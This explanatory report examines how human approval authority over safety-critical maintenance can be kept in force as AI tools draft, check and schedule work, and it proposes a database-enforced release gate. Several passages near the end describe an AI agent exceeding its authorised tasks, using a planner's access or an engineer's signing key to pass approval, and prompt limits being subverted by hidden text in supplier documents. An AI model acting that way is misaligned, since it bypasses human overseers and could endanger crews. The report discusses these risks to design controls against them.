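# Keeping human approval in force when AI helps plan, check and release safety-critical maintenance

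## How safety-critical maintenance is planned, approved and released

Safety-critical maintenance is the inspection, repair and replacement of equipment whose failure could kill people or cause a major accident. Airlines do it on aircraft, navies on submarines, power companies on nuclear plants, and chemical and oil companies on process plants that hold flammable or toxic material under pressure. In all of these industries, repaired equipment can return to operation only after an authorised person formally decides that it may. This decision is called the release.

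Approval authority is the power to decide whether maintenance work may start, whether it may change, whether the result is good enough to accept and whether it may be released. It belongs to named, qualified people, who see only part of the job themselves. An officer who approves a valve repair has usually not watched the mechanic fit the valve, and has certainly not watched the foundry cast it. The officer relies on instructions, certificates, test readings and other people's signatures. A sound decision therefore depends heavily on who prepared those records and how, and AI tools now prepare some of them.

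### One job: a leaking seawater valve

A hypothetical submarine repair shows how the chain works. The names of its phases come from US nuclear plants, and the signatures come from the US Navy. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole nuclear plant process for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Airlines and process plants follow a broadly similar sequence, with their own names and forms.

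The job begins when a sailor on rounds notices water weeping past the stem of a valve in a seawater cooling line. The leak is small, but the sea is on the other side of that valve, at the full pressure of the boat's depth. The sailor decides only to report it, and leaves a short entry that gives the valve, the time and what the sailor saw. Nuclear plants call such an entry a condition report. (Work can also start without a fault, from a planned upgrade or a periodic inspection.)

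Staff then screen the fault to decide how serious it is. US nuclear plants distinguish a "condition adverse to quality" from a significant one. The record at this stage consists of that label and a work request. If someone files a leak as a housekeeping matter, its repair will probably wait.

During scoping, staff turn the request into a work order. They determine the job's priority, its risk, its effect on operations and the kind of workers it needs, and they split it into separate activities. Repacking a valve may take an hour, but workers may also have to put up scaffolding, strip insulation off the pipe and set up controls that keep loose objects out of the open line.

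The planner then writes the work package, which is the approved set of instructions, materials, drawings, tests and sign-offs for the job. Planners often update the package from the last similar job, which saves time but can carry an old mistake forward. The Navy's version must cover the entire job and be self-contained, and it includes blank forms for recording any departure from the specification. Before work starts, every work centre involved reviews the contents to check that the requirements are correct and in the right order.

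Suppose the package calls for a new stem in Monel K-500, a nickel-copper alloy. The storeroom also holds stems in Monel 400, which look much the same but are weaker. Material control guards against a mix-up by checking that the part matches the drawing, can be traced to its source, and is fit for the job. An inspector examines the stem on arrival, compares its markings with its papers, and accepts or rejects it. The record is a material certificate that links the installed part to its supplier. For systems where the wrong alloy would be most dangerous, the Navy has a special category of material, Level I, which requires the highest confidence in the metal's identity.

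Meanwhile, a scheduler chooses a slot for the job based on staffing, delivery times for parts and the planner's risk limits. The risk limits matter because two jobs that are each safe alone may not be safe on the same afternoon. In a nuclear plant, the slot is then "frozen" and the job is assigned to named workers.

Before anyone may open the valve, the crew must shut the sea out of that stretch of pipe. The Navy records permission for the work on the *Work Authorization Form*, a single sheet from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the building and upkeep of US warships. The repair team signs that it is ready. On a submarine, a qualified watch officer or a designated official from the repair side then signs a line on whether the job affects the ship's safety. The form also has space for anyone else who must concur.

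A qualified member of the ship's crew then sets the isolating valves and hangs a warning tag on each one. A second crew member independently checks every position and adds a second signature. The repair team may witness this check but may not move the valves. The watch officer, who is in charge at that hour, signs that the tags are up. The officer and the repair team then jointly sign that the pipe is in the right condition (drained and free of pressure, for instance) and that work may start.

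The mechanic follows the package and signs for each step, and an inspector checks work that will later be hidden, such as the valve's inner sealing face before the cover goes back on. If that face is also damaged and the package covers only the stem, the package does not authorise repairing the face. NAVSEA's *Work Authorization Form Revision Sheet* has a new set of authorisation signatures for changes to the form.

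The crew then tests the valve, perhaps by raising the pressure in the line and watching for leaks, and records the pressure, duration and result. Somebody chose this test before the work began, which matters because a team that picks its test after the repair can pick one that the repair will pass. The original form has boxes for a test written on the form, a test in the technical instructions, a formal test programme or no test.

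Close-out takes three entries on the form. The leader of the repair team, or of the ship's division that did the job, signs that the work is complete. The watch officer or the repair team signs that testing is complete. Both of them sign to close the form. Before the ship sails, each work centre and the quality assurance officer check the package again for gaps and errors. The Navy uses the term "objective quality evidence" for the recorded facts in the package, such as test data and material certificates.

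The last step is release, when an authorized officer decides that the line may carry seawater again. Whether the submarine may sail and dive is a wider decision, and one closed form is only a small part of its basis.

### Three decisions and several people

Organisations keep permission to start, acceptance of the work and release to operation separate, although a single signature could in principle cover all three. They do so because each is a different decision based on different evidence, and any of them can be right while another is wrong.

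Permission to start depends on the state of the ship at that hour, including whether the crew has isolated the line and whether another team is relying on the same pump. If either is misjudged, even a skilled mechanic with a correct work package can flood a compartment. Acceptance depends on whether the mechanic fitted the specified stem, followed the steps and got a joint that held pressure. The watch officer who let the work begin may know very little about this. Release depends on what other work is unfinished. If another team has removed a section of pipe ten metres downstream, the repaired valve has to stay shut even if the repair is good.

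The Navy form only partly separates these decisions. The repair team may sign both that the work is complete and that the testing is complete, so one organisation could judge its own work twice. Those signatures are not enough on their own, because the ship's watch officer must also sign the last line. In European aviation, certifying staff have the authority to release an aircraft or component after maintenance, and that authority carries legal duties.

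The planner, worker and inspector are often different people because someone who misreads a drawing while doing a job will probably misread it the same way while checking it. *The Division Officer*, an older US Navy training text, has a flat rule for workshop supervisors that nobody does the final inspection on their own work. Independent verification is the general form of that rule. It means using a different person or method to go back to the original evidence, not just to review the first person's result.

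Having separate people review a job also brings in different knowledge. In a nuclear plant, chemists ask how the job will affect the water, and radiation protection staff ask what dose the workers will receive. A valve mechanic might not think of either question. These checks take time and money, and organisations do not apply them evenly. The Navy grades its controls by how much confidence a repair needs, and jobs at the lowest grade normally get very little inspection or testing.

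### Where AI tools enter

Most of the steps before the physical work starts consist of reading, comparing and writing, which is why people want to use AI for them. Al Rashdan and colleagues broke the maintenance process at nuclear plants into more than 130 decisions and actions, estimated the staff time each one takes, and judged which of them AI could take over. Planning was the most expensive phase, at over 42% of the total cost, and the one they judged almost fully automatable. They estimated that AI could save $7.72 million of the $7.79 million that planning costs per reactor unit per year, but only 40% of the cost of the physical work. They put the total saving at $14.5 million per unit per year, although the savings for the six phases in their summary add up to just under $14 million. These figures are projections from estimated staff hours, and a plant might save much less in practice.

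On the valve job, AI could be used before the leak starts, through tools that predict failures from slow changes in sensor data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes how this works for airlines. A slight rise in engine vibration may not justify action alone, but a model that compares it with the history of similar aircraft can mark a part for inspection before it fails. The article gives no figures for how often such predictions are right. It also describes tools that compare photographs of an aircraft's exterior, many taken by drones, with earlier images and known patterns of damage to pick out areas for a closer look. Experienced inspectors still decide whether the aircraft is airworthy.

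Software can sort fault reports once they are filed. By August 2024, one US utility was using MIRACLE, a set of text-analysis tools from Idaho National Laboratory, to help screen its condition reports. A scheduling optimiser can then search for an order of jobs that fits the available staff, parts and deadlines. Airlines use similar software for flights, with models that analyse operational data and recommend schedule changes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. A maintenance optimiser might suggest Thursday for the valve job because the stem arrives on Wednesday.

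Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text, suit the planner's work because they can search the manuals for the right procedure and draft the package from it. Al Rashdan and colleagues demonstrated both generating documents and reviewing existing ones on examples from nuclear work. They estimated that review would save more money than any other function, around $4 million per unit per year, but judged that neither review nor generation was ready for deployment. That judgement is from August 2024, and language models have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about the tools a planner could buy today.

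They were more confident about comparison, the function that finds similar text, and considered it ready for use. A tool that matches parts to certificates relies on a similar function, but similar text can lead it to the wrong match. "Monel 400" and "Monel K-500" differ by only a few characters, and their certificates share most of their wording. A useful matching tool has to base its decision on the characters that differ.

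An agent can do more than any of these. It is an AI system, usually a language model, that can operate other software and carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. With permission to write to the maintenance system, it could open the work order for the valve, reserve the stem, move the job to Thursday and mark a step complete.

### Four roles for a tool

How a tool can affect the valve job depends more on the role an organisation gives it than on its software. A drafting tool produces text for a person to adopt, such as the steps of the work package. A careful reader can find a wrong torque value in the draft, but a missing step is harder to notice. An advisory tool recommends a choice, which a person accepts or rejects.

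A tool that checks compares a record with a requirement and flags any mismatch. Its dangerous mistake is missing a mismatch, because if it wrongly passes the certificate for the weaker stem, the screen looks the same as it would for the right one. A tool that acts makes changes itself, so if it reserves the wrong stem or marks an unfinished step as done, the change takes effect before anybody has looked.

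In practice the roles overlap. The optimiser is advising when it only suggests Thursday, but acting when it has write access to the schedule. If its suggestion goes into the schedule automatically unless somebody objects by noon, it is more or less acting, even if the procedure describes it as advising. When one language model drafts the valve package and then checks it, the check may repeat the model's misreading of the drawing, much as a mechanic's check of their own work would. Such a check does not count as independent verification. The output remains an unverified recommendation until somebody compares it with a source other than the tool, such as the drawing or the certificate.

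People disagree about how far this should go. Al Rashdan and colleagues aim for a fully or partly automated process in which a machine makes decisions as well as carrying out actions. The airline tools don't go nearly that far, and neither does the valve job described here, because the watch officer still signs the form. But if AI drafted the package, chose the slot, matched the certificate and went through the records, the officer would be deciding from information that the tools had largely assembled, with little else to check it against. The signature could then become a formality even though no one had chosen to give the decision away. What limits keep permission to start, acceptance and release with people when a tool does much of the preparation?

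## What the rules say about who may approve, and about AI tools

The law answers that question clearly for release and much less clearly for the work that leads up to it. Aviation and nuclear rules, most of them older than modern AI, already reserve certain decisions for qualified people. Regulators are now writing separate rules about AI, but much of that work is still at the stage of drafts and roadmaps. (Navies follow their own instructions, so neither set of rules governs the submarine valve.)

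### Releasing an aircraft in Europe

Companies that maintain airliners in the EU work under Part-145, an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014). Under point 145.A.50 of that annex, an aircraft may not fly after maintenance until certifying staff have issued a certificate of release to service. The person who issues it must first have "verified that all the maintenance that was ordered has been properly carried out" and considered whether the mechanics had and used the right maintenance data, such as manuals and drawings. There must also be no known non-compliance that endangers flight safety.

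The word "known" leaves a gap. If a tool reads the records and misses a defect that someone logged last month, the signer may never learn of it, and the release can go ahead with the defect still there.

Part-145 also sets out who can be certifying staff. With a few exceptions, they need an aircraft maintenance licence, at least six months of relevant work in any two-year period, and regular retraining. They must be at least 21. The organisation assesses each person and issues a personal authorisation that lists what they may release. No software could meet these conditions, although they were presumably not written with software in mind.

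When a large aircraft goes into the hangar for heavy maintenance, one person with a category C licence signs for the whole check. Other licensed engineers must first make sure that each task and inspection met the standard. The signer confirms that they have done this and that the team has completed everything the customer ordered. The signer also assesses the effect of any work left undone. The law therefore lets the signer rely on other people's checks, but only if those people are licensed. A tool can summarise the engineers' findings for the signer, but it cannot replace the engineers.

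The UK kept Part-145 when it left the EU, but its release rule differs from the EU's in one respect. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, certifying staff issue the certificate "when it has been verified" that the work was done properly. The rule doesn't specify who must verify the work, so a company could try to argue that its software did so and that the engineer only had to issue the certificate. That argument is weak, because under the CAA's official guidance, *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance*, the certificate should identify the person who issued it. However, only the EU wording excludes the argument.

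### Checks, parts and work cards

European law is looser about the steps before release. Point 145.A.48 requires an "error-capturing method" after critical tasks, which are those where an error could directly endanger the flight. One such method is an independent inspection, in which a second qualified person examines the first person's work. But guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2016), treats this as only one possibility. The UK CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* gives others, including a visual inspection and a functional test, and requires the organisation to make sure that its method is adequate for the work. A camera system that compares the finished assembly with a reference photograph could arguably qualify as an error-capturing method.

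The rules on parts are even less restrictive. Under point 145.A.42, material must come with papers that clearly relate to it, state that it conforms to its specification, and give its manufacturing source and supplier. The organisation must be satisfied that the material is right, but the rule doesn't specify who must check it. A company could therefore leave certificate matching to a tool without breaking the letter of this rule, if its procedures allowed it.

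Point 145.A.45 allows computer-generated work cards, the sheets that mechanics follow and sign. The company must either transcribe the manual accurately onto the card or refer precisely to the task in the manual. It can change a maintenance instruction only through a set procedure. It must also show that the new version is at least as good as the original and tell the original's author about the change.

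This is a problem for language models because they readily reword text. Suppose a manual's instruction is to tighten a nut and then back it off a quarter turn, and a model drops the second step while smoothing the sentence. The card is then an inaccurate transcription. If a planner notices the difference and prefers the new version, that is a change to the instruction and needs the full procedure. A tool that finds the right task and links to it avoids this problem.

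### US airlines

The American equivalents are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), where Part 43 applies to maintenance in general. Under section 43.9, the person who approves the work puts their signature, certificate number and kind of certificate in the record. The signature is the approval for return to service, but only for the work performed.

Part 121 adds requirements for airlines. After maintenance, an airline may not operate the aircraft until it has an airworthiness release or a suitable log entry, and an authorised, certificated mechanic or repairman must sign the release. Under section 121.709, that person certifies that the work followed the airline's manual, that an authorised person inspected every item that required inspection, that no known condition (the word "known" appears here too) makes the aircraft unairworthy, and that the aircraft is safe to operate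 as far as this work is concerned.

US law is stricter than European law on second checks. Airlines must designate the jobs where bad work or a wrong part could endanger the aircraft. Under section 121.371, the "required inspections" of these jobs must be done by an inspector who is certificated, trained, qualified and authorised, and who did not do the work. Under section 121.369, only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector's decision. The camera system that might pass as an error-capturing method in Europe could help a US inspector, but it could not perform the required inspection.

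### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants follow 18 quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the part of the federal regulations that covers reactor licensing. If the leaking valve belonged to a reactor's safety-related cooling system, these criteria would apply to most of its repair.

Under Criterion VIII, the plant must be able to trace the new stem by its part number, serial number or heat number (which identifies the batch of metal), so that nobody installs the wrong material. Criterion XI requires a written test procedure with acceptance limits, and someone must evaluate the result against them. Under Criterion XIV, stamps, tags or other markings must show which inspections and tests an item has passed, so that nobody skips one by accident. If the stem turns out to be the wrong alloy, Criterion XV requires the plant to identify it, document the problem and, normally, set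 the stem aside. The plant must then accept, reject, repair or rework it under a documented procedure.

Most of this concerns what the plant must achieve, not who must do it. A tool could update a stem's inspection status without violating any of these four criteria. Criterion X, however, requires inspections to be done by "individuals other than those who performed the activity being inspected". It also provides for hold points, where work stops until a designated representative consents. Criterion XVII requires inspection records to identify "the inspector or data recorder". When the rule appeared in 1970, "data recorder" presumably meant a person, but a lawyer might now read it to include a device.

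A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), applies to scheduling. Before maintenance, the plant must assess and manage the increase in risk that the work may cause. It can limit the assessment to equipment that matters to public safety. The rule doesn't require any particular person to sign the assessment, and plants already use software to calculate the risk of taking several systems out of service at once. An AI scheduler could differ from this software by both proposing the jobs and assessing whether they are safe together.

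### EASA's four levels

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorted AI by its relationship with the human user. The maintenance examples in the last column below are not EASA's.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Cleans up sensor histories in the background |
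| 1 | Helps a person to find information, analyse it or decide | Drafts a work card or suggests a slot for a job |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight | Reserves a part and moves the job while a planner watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Closes routine job cards overnight |

Most planning and checking tools would fall into Level 1. The level depends on who formally makes the decision, so a tool that recommends accepting a certificate is at Level 1 if a storekeeper clicks "accept", even if the storekeeper has never disagreed with it. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how much an organisation relies on a tool. EASA seems aware of this, since the same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

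### Rules still in draft

EASA published its formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance (evidence that a system does what it should), human factors and ethics, and is meant to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as new and technology-independent rather than adapted from existing regulations. Point 145.A.50 would therefore stay as it is for now.

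Changes to maintenance law would come with a second proposal. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole task, lists Regulation 1321/2014 among the rules to amend and maintenance organisations among those affected. But EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work included only the first proposal. EASA's consultation list shows that a separate update of the continuing airworthiness rules closed for comments in April 2026, but that update belongs to a different rulemaking task.

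EASA has also been publishing non-binding concept papers that preview possible requirements. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its maintenance examples were corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has flown, and finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. Waller's 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gave visual inspection and troubleshooting as the maintenance uses. These uses don't include drafting work packages or matching certificates.

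EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that language models also come into scope. It also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. This appears to be meant for highly automated operations, not for signing off maintenance. If EASA ever extended it to maintenance records, software would oversee the AI tools used for those records in place of a person.

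### When a tool needs qualification

EASA's September 2026 paper contains a more useful test for maintenance, based on how a tool's output is checked and used. The tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

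A planner could use an unqualified tool to draft a work card if they compare every step and value on the card with the manual. A tool that matches material certificates and sends each "pass" straight to the stores would need to be qualified, because the stores rely on its result.

DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, requires a tool to be qualified if it removes, reduces or automates a step and nobody verifies its output. EASA is applying similar logic to AI tools in approved organisations, which include maintenance companies. This is a position in a conference paper and not yet an enforceable rule.

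EASA also has not spelled out what qualification would involve for a maintenance tool. Waller's presentation shows AI-based tools as a separate stream of work. The September paper's general list for AI assurance includes defined requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). For the certificate matcher, that might mean testing it on poor scans and near-identical alloy names, then keeping to the tested version. Keeping to one version could be difficult if the company rents a language model from a supplier that keeps updating it.

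### The FAA and the NRC

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. One of its principles is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person, which helps keep responsibility with people and companies. The roadmap is a plan for future work and adds nothing to the signature requirements in Parts 43 and 121.

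The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, published an AI strategic plan in 2023. The plan has a scale similar to EASA's, running from no AI to a machine that decides without human intervention. The NRC also commissioned Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The institute's 2024 analysis identified one kind of gap as "implied manual actions", where the guidance assumes that a person does the task but doesn't require it.

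That finding matters for approval because a rule that only implies a human reviewer gives much weaker protection than one that requires a human. If a guide describes how "the reviewer" evaluates a test record, a plant could argue that a tool can be the reviewer. The NRC would then have to decide whether the term was meant to require a person or whether nobody had considered an alternative.

### The EU AI Act

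The EU AI Act is a general law that puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. A company that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

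Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each AI output. The Act requires two people to confirm certain matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but it has no similar rule for maintenance. An engineer who can override a tool but never does might satisfy much of Article 14, at least on paper.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aviation products. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA is doing this through NPA 2025-07. The Act doesn't cover military systems, including naval submarines.

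The Act can cover AI used with other maintained systems in two main ways. The first applies to AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second applies to safety components in the operation of certain infrastructure, including electricity, gas and water supply. A protective system in a power station could qualify. A tool that drafts the station's work packages is a harder case, because a bad draft can endanger people but the tool itself doesn't protect anything. The Act also exempts some infrastructure tools that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, and a developer might well claim that drafting is such a task.

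The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates work based on a person's behaviour or traits. A maintenance scheduler that picks mechanics by their past error rates might therefore count as high-risk, on grounds of employment rights rather than accident risk.

None of these duties is in force yet. Under the European Commission's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

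### Can software already sign?

For aircraft release, a rule that names a qualified person already bars an AI signature. An AI system can't hold a European maintenance licence, meet the minimum age of 21 or give a US mechanic's certificate number with its signature. EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)* also makes the person or organisation that performs maintenance responsible for it, and makes the airline ultimately responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft.

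A company couldn't get around this by giving software an engineer's password. The engineer would not have verified anything, so the certificate would be false even if the signature looked genuine.

But the argument covers only the release certificate and, in the US, required inspections. It does not cover what the signer reads before signing, or decisions that the law gives to "the organisation", such as whether a batch of material meets its specification. If an engineer releases an aircraft after reading an AI summary of 300 job cards, the certificate has a qualified human signature, and the only open question is whether the engineer "verified" the work. Part-145 allows reliance on licensed colleagues, so the engineer has a reasonable defence if those colleagues really checked the cards. The defence is poor if the tool did the checking and they clicked through, but an auditor would struggle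 to tell from the signatures alone which had happened.

### Verification in name only

EASA's qualification test has a similar weakness. It depends on the words "fully and independently", which the September paper doesn't define. Companies have a reason to interpret them loosely, because if a quick look counts as verification, they avoid both the staff time that real verification takes on every job and qualification, which would probably be expensive.

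Suppose a tool matches 400 certificates in a week, and a person needs five minutes to compare one certificate with its drawing. Checking them all would take over 33 hours. If, according to the log, one person approved all 400 in two hours, they spent an average of 18 seconds on each. That might be a sensible spot check, but it isn't full verification, so under EASA's test the tool should have been qualified.

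A check can lack independence even when the checker takes plenty of time. A planner who reads only the tool's explanation of a match, and not the certificate, is checking the tool's output against itself. A second language model might help, but if both models read the same bad scan, they can easily make the same mistake. At a minimum, the organisation should be able to show which original documents the checker opened and how long they spent on them. Those records don't prove that the checker was paying attention, which is a question for experiments, not law.

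Tools that search for problems are the most difficult case. If a tool reads 10,000 maintenance records and flags 12, an engineer can verify the 12 in a morning, but the tool may have missed problems in the other 9,988. Fully verifying the output would mean reading those too, so the tool would save no time. An organisation that uses such a tool to replace a full review is relying on it, however carefully its engineers check the flagged records, and by EASA's test the tool needs qualification. It doesn't need qualification if the engineers still do the full review and use the tool as an additional check.

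### A signature on every item, or qualified tools for some

One response is to require a human signature on everything that AI touches. This is simple to audit, and there is always someone to question when a job goes wrong. The person signing may also notice things that are not in the record, such as a part that feels too light. This requirement also avoids having to qualify tools that nobody yet knows how to qualify.

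If people must approve every item, they sign hundreds of trivial ones and give the important ones the same few seconds as the rest. Existing law already avoids this. Europe requires error-capturing methods after critical tasks, US airlines designate which items need a second inspector, and nuclear plants can limit their risk assessments to equipment that matters to public safety. A company may have no idea how often a tired storekeeper misreads a certificate, but a qualified tool at least comes with evidence of how often it is wrong.

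Using qualified tools on low-risk items seems good in principle but premature in practice. EASA has not finished its work on AI tools, so a European company has no settled way to qualify a certificate matcher. Until EASA finishes, full human verification is the safer choice for any output that affects safety, and release should stay with certifying staff even after that.

Even with a working qualification scheme, someone would have to decide which items are low-risk, and mistakes in that decision can be hard to see. A human error on a cheap washer usually affects one job, but a tool that misreads the washer's specification may approve the same wrong part for every aircraft in the fleet. A bracket may also look trivial but hold a cable away from a flight control. A qualified person should therefore set the risk category before the tool receives the job, and the tool should be unable to change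 it.

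## How a release gate can stop unverified recommendations

A release gate is a point that work or equipment cannot pass until it meets stated conditions and an authorised person approves it. The gate takes away an AI tool's access to change a risk category. A procedure that only forbids the change does little if the tool can still make it. The maintenance system, the database that holds a site's work orders, parts records and signatures, can enforce the gate much as a bank's software refuses a large payment until a second employee approves it.

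### The states of a work package

A release gate depends on a clear record of each job's progress. One workable scheme gives a work package seven states: draft, approved, in work, suspended, tested, closed and released. The permitted changes of state for the leaking seawater valve might look like this.

| Change of state | Who or what may cause it |
|---|---|
| New to draft | A planner or the AI tool |
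| Draft to approved | The person with approval authority for the package, who signs one exact revision |
| Approved to in work | The watch officer and the repair team, who sign together |
| In work to suspended | Anyone on the job, or the maintenance system when something the approval rested on changes |
| Suspended to in work | The watch officer and the repair team, who sign a fresh approval |
| Suspended to draft | A planner, when the package itself has to change |
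| In work to tested | The person who ran the test, who signs the readings |
| Tested to suspended | The maintenance system, if a reading is missing or outside its limits |
| Tested to closed | The watch officer and the repair team leader, who accept the work |
| Closed to released | The authorised officer (in European aviation, certifying staff) |

Under this scheme, software can stop a job, but only people can move it forward once the package leaves draft. The rule is stricter about moving forward because starting a job by mistake can let seawater into an open pipe, while stopping one by mistake wastes an afternoon.

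The AI tool appears only in the top row. It can still propose a change to a job already under way, but the proposal becomes a new draft and the approved package stays the same. If the tool writes revision 4 while the mechanic is working to revision 3, the mechanic's tablet keeps showing revision 3 until somebody approves revision 4.

The database enforces this through ordinary access rights. The tool has its own account, which can read most records but write only to drafts. If the tool tries to mark a step complete, the database rejects the change, whatever the reason for the attempt. A limit that exists only in the tool's prompt, such as "never approve a package", is a much weaker safeguard, because a language model may not follow it, and text hidden in a supplier's document can sometimes steer the model away from it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over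 safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

A site can easily fail to keep the agent's account separate from the planner's. An agent that works by operating the planner's own computer has all of the planner's rights. If those include the right to approve, the agent can pass the release gate without human approval, even though the site's procedures require it.

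### What an approval covers

An approval covers one job, and it ends if any of these changes after the authorised person signs: the package revision, the identities of the materials, the test conditions, the state of the equipment or the phase of the work.

| Item | What the officer approved | A change that ends the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Package revision | Revision 3 | A planner issues revision 4 |
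| Material identities | A Monel K-500 stem with a given heat number | The storeroom issues a Monel 400 stem |
| Test conditions | Water at a stated pressure for ten minutes | The test pump cannot reach that pressure |
| Equipment state | Line drained, all six tags in place | Another team clears one of the tags |
| Work phase | Repair, with the line open | The crew moves on to the pressure test |

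The last row describes normal progress rather than a fault. Permission to work on an open, drained pipe shouldn't carry over to filling it with water under pressure, so the test needs its own approval.

NAVSEA's revision sheet also provides for new signatures after a change, but unlike the gate, a paper form works only if somebody notices the change and fetches the form.

The approver has to decide how exact each match must be. If any K-500 stem that meets the specification would do, the approval can name the alloy and the specification, and it will remain valid if one such stem is swapped for another. If the heat number matters, the approval should include it. A test pressure needs a range because gauge readings vary slightly. These tolerances are engineering decisions, so an AI tool may suggest them in the draft, but they should take effect only when the approver signs them.

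### The rule as pseudocode

The maintenance system can apply the same rule at every gate, including release:

```
function may_pass(job, step):
    a = latest approval for this job and this step
    if a is missing or cancelled:               return BLOCK
    if a.signer is not authorised for step:     return BLOCK

    for item in [package_revision, material_identities,
                 test_conditions, equipment_state, work_phase]:
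        if a[item] is missing:                  return BLOCK
        if job[item] is missing:                return BLOCK
        if job[item] does not match a[item]:
            cancel a
            return BLOCK

    for r in AI recommendations used in job:
        if r has no independent verification:   return BLOCK

    return PASS
```

The program releases the job only in its last line, which it reaches only if every check has succeeded. If the storeroom scanner has failed and nobody has recorded which stem the mechanic took, the material identity is missing, and the program doesn't release the job until somebody looks at the stem.

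The two lines about missing information are needed because a simpler rule could let a job pass when a field is empty. In many programming languages two empty fields count as equal, so a job with no recorded material would match an approval that names no material. In SQL databases, a comparison with an empty field gives neither "true" nor "false", so a rule that blocks only when two values differ will not block the job.

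The values for the job also have to come from outside the package. If the software fills in "Monel K-500" by copying it from the approved instructions, the match will always succeed, even if the stem is made of something else. The material should come from a scan of the markings on the stem itself (not on its box), the equipment state from the tag log, and the test pressure from the gauge.

A cancelled approval should stay cancelled even if the value that changed returns to what it was. If another team clears a tag at ten o'clock and hangs it again at eleven, the record looks the same as before, but the pipe may have filled with water in between. The system therefore has to compare the values whenever one of them changes. If it checks only when someone asks to move the job forward, it will miss that the tag was off for an hour.

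### Signatures that lapse

Existing guidance covers much of the signature design. The FAA's *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals*, an advisory circular whose current text on signatures dates from December 2024, lists what makes an electronic signature valid. The signature must be unique to the signer, under the signer's sole control, and made by a deliberate action. Nobody may alter the signed information without a new signature. When someone makes a new entry to correct a signed record, the old signature should become invalid. The circular is advice, not law, according to the FAA's entry for it, but the agency may question signatures that lack these elements.

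A release gate needs approval to lapse automatically when an approved record is unlocked, and some commercial software already does this. According to LogTen's *Is the signature feature compliant with FAA Advisory Circular 120-78*, signing a flight record in its pilot logbook locks the record, and unlocking it for any reason deletes the signature, so the instructor has to sign again. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and a logbook is far simpler than a work package.

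The most secure version is a digital signature. The software calculates a short code from the whole record and combines it with a secret key that only the signer has. If anyone later changes a single character, the code no longer matches and the system detects that the signature is invalid. A signature doesn't protect the pipe itself, because a team can fit the wrong stem without changing the package. The pseudocode therefore compares the approval with fresh readings as well as checking who signed.

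If the engineer's signing key sits on a computer that an AI agent can operate, the agent could in principle sign with it, and the engineer would not have sole control of the key. Requiring a physical card and a PIN entered for each signature would prevent this and add a few seconds each time.

The FAA circular also recommends that a signature apply "only to what the signer is able to review". An engineer who reads an AI summary of 300 job cards should therefore sign the cards themselves and be able to open them, because the summary isn't the record. But a link to the cards would meet this standard even if the engineer never clicked it, so the site also needs a log of which cards the engineer opened.

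### A record behind each recommendation

The last loop in the pseudocode works only if the system keeps a separate record for every AI recommendation that enters a package. For the valve stem, that record would contain the recommendation, the drawing and revision it came from, the model's name and exact version, and the instructions the model received. It would also contain the name of the person who verified the recommendation, the original document they used and what they concluded.

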